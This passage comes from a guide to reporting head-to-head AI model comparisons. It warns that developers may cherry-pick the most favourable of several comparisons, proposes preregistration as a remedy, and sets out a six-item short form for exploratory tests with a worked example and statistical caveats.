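Developers can also abuse a reporting standard. The Canadian institute warns that rigid requirements may encourage gaming. A developer could run five comparisons and complete the form for the most favourable one without mentioning the others. The ninth item forbids this, but readers cannot detect a violation from the form alone. Registering each comparison publicly before it starts would help, because anyone could then see which registered tests had no published result.

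### A shorter form for exploratory tests

A small team that wants to share an early result can use a shorter form with six items:

1. the word "exploratory";
2. the models and their versions;
3. the number and source of the prompts;
4. who judged, and whether they were blind;
5. wins, losses and ties, with a 95% interval;
6. the number of other versions or comparisons the team tried.

An entry might read: "This was an exploratory test. We wrote 40 prompts, and two of us each judged the answers to 20 of them blind. Model A (version of 3 May) won 18, model B (version of 20 April) won 15, and 7 were ties. Counting each tie as half a win, A's win rate was 54%, with a 95% interval of 39% to 68%. We tested three versions of A, and this was the second." With fewer than about 15 prompts, the team should give the counts without an interval, because the usual methods are unreliable for samples that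 small.

The short form omits the margin, so it cannot support a claim of equivalence or non-inferiority. It also omits the style adjustment and most checks on the judges, so a clear win may reflect longer answers or a bias the judges share. A team that wants to claim more has to run a new test with new prompts and complete the full form. Adding votes to the exploratory test is not enough, because the team would be choosing its claim and margin after seeing part of the result.

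The short form is also unsuitable for any safety result that a developer uses to justify a release. If a model has no failures in forty trials, its true failure rate could still be 7%.
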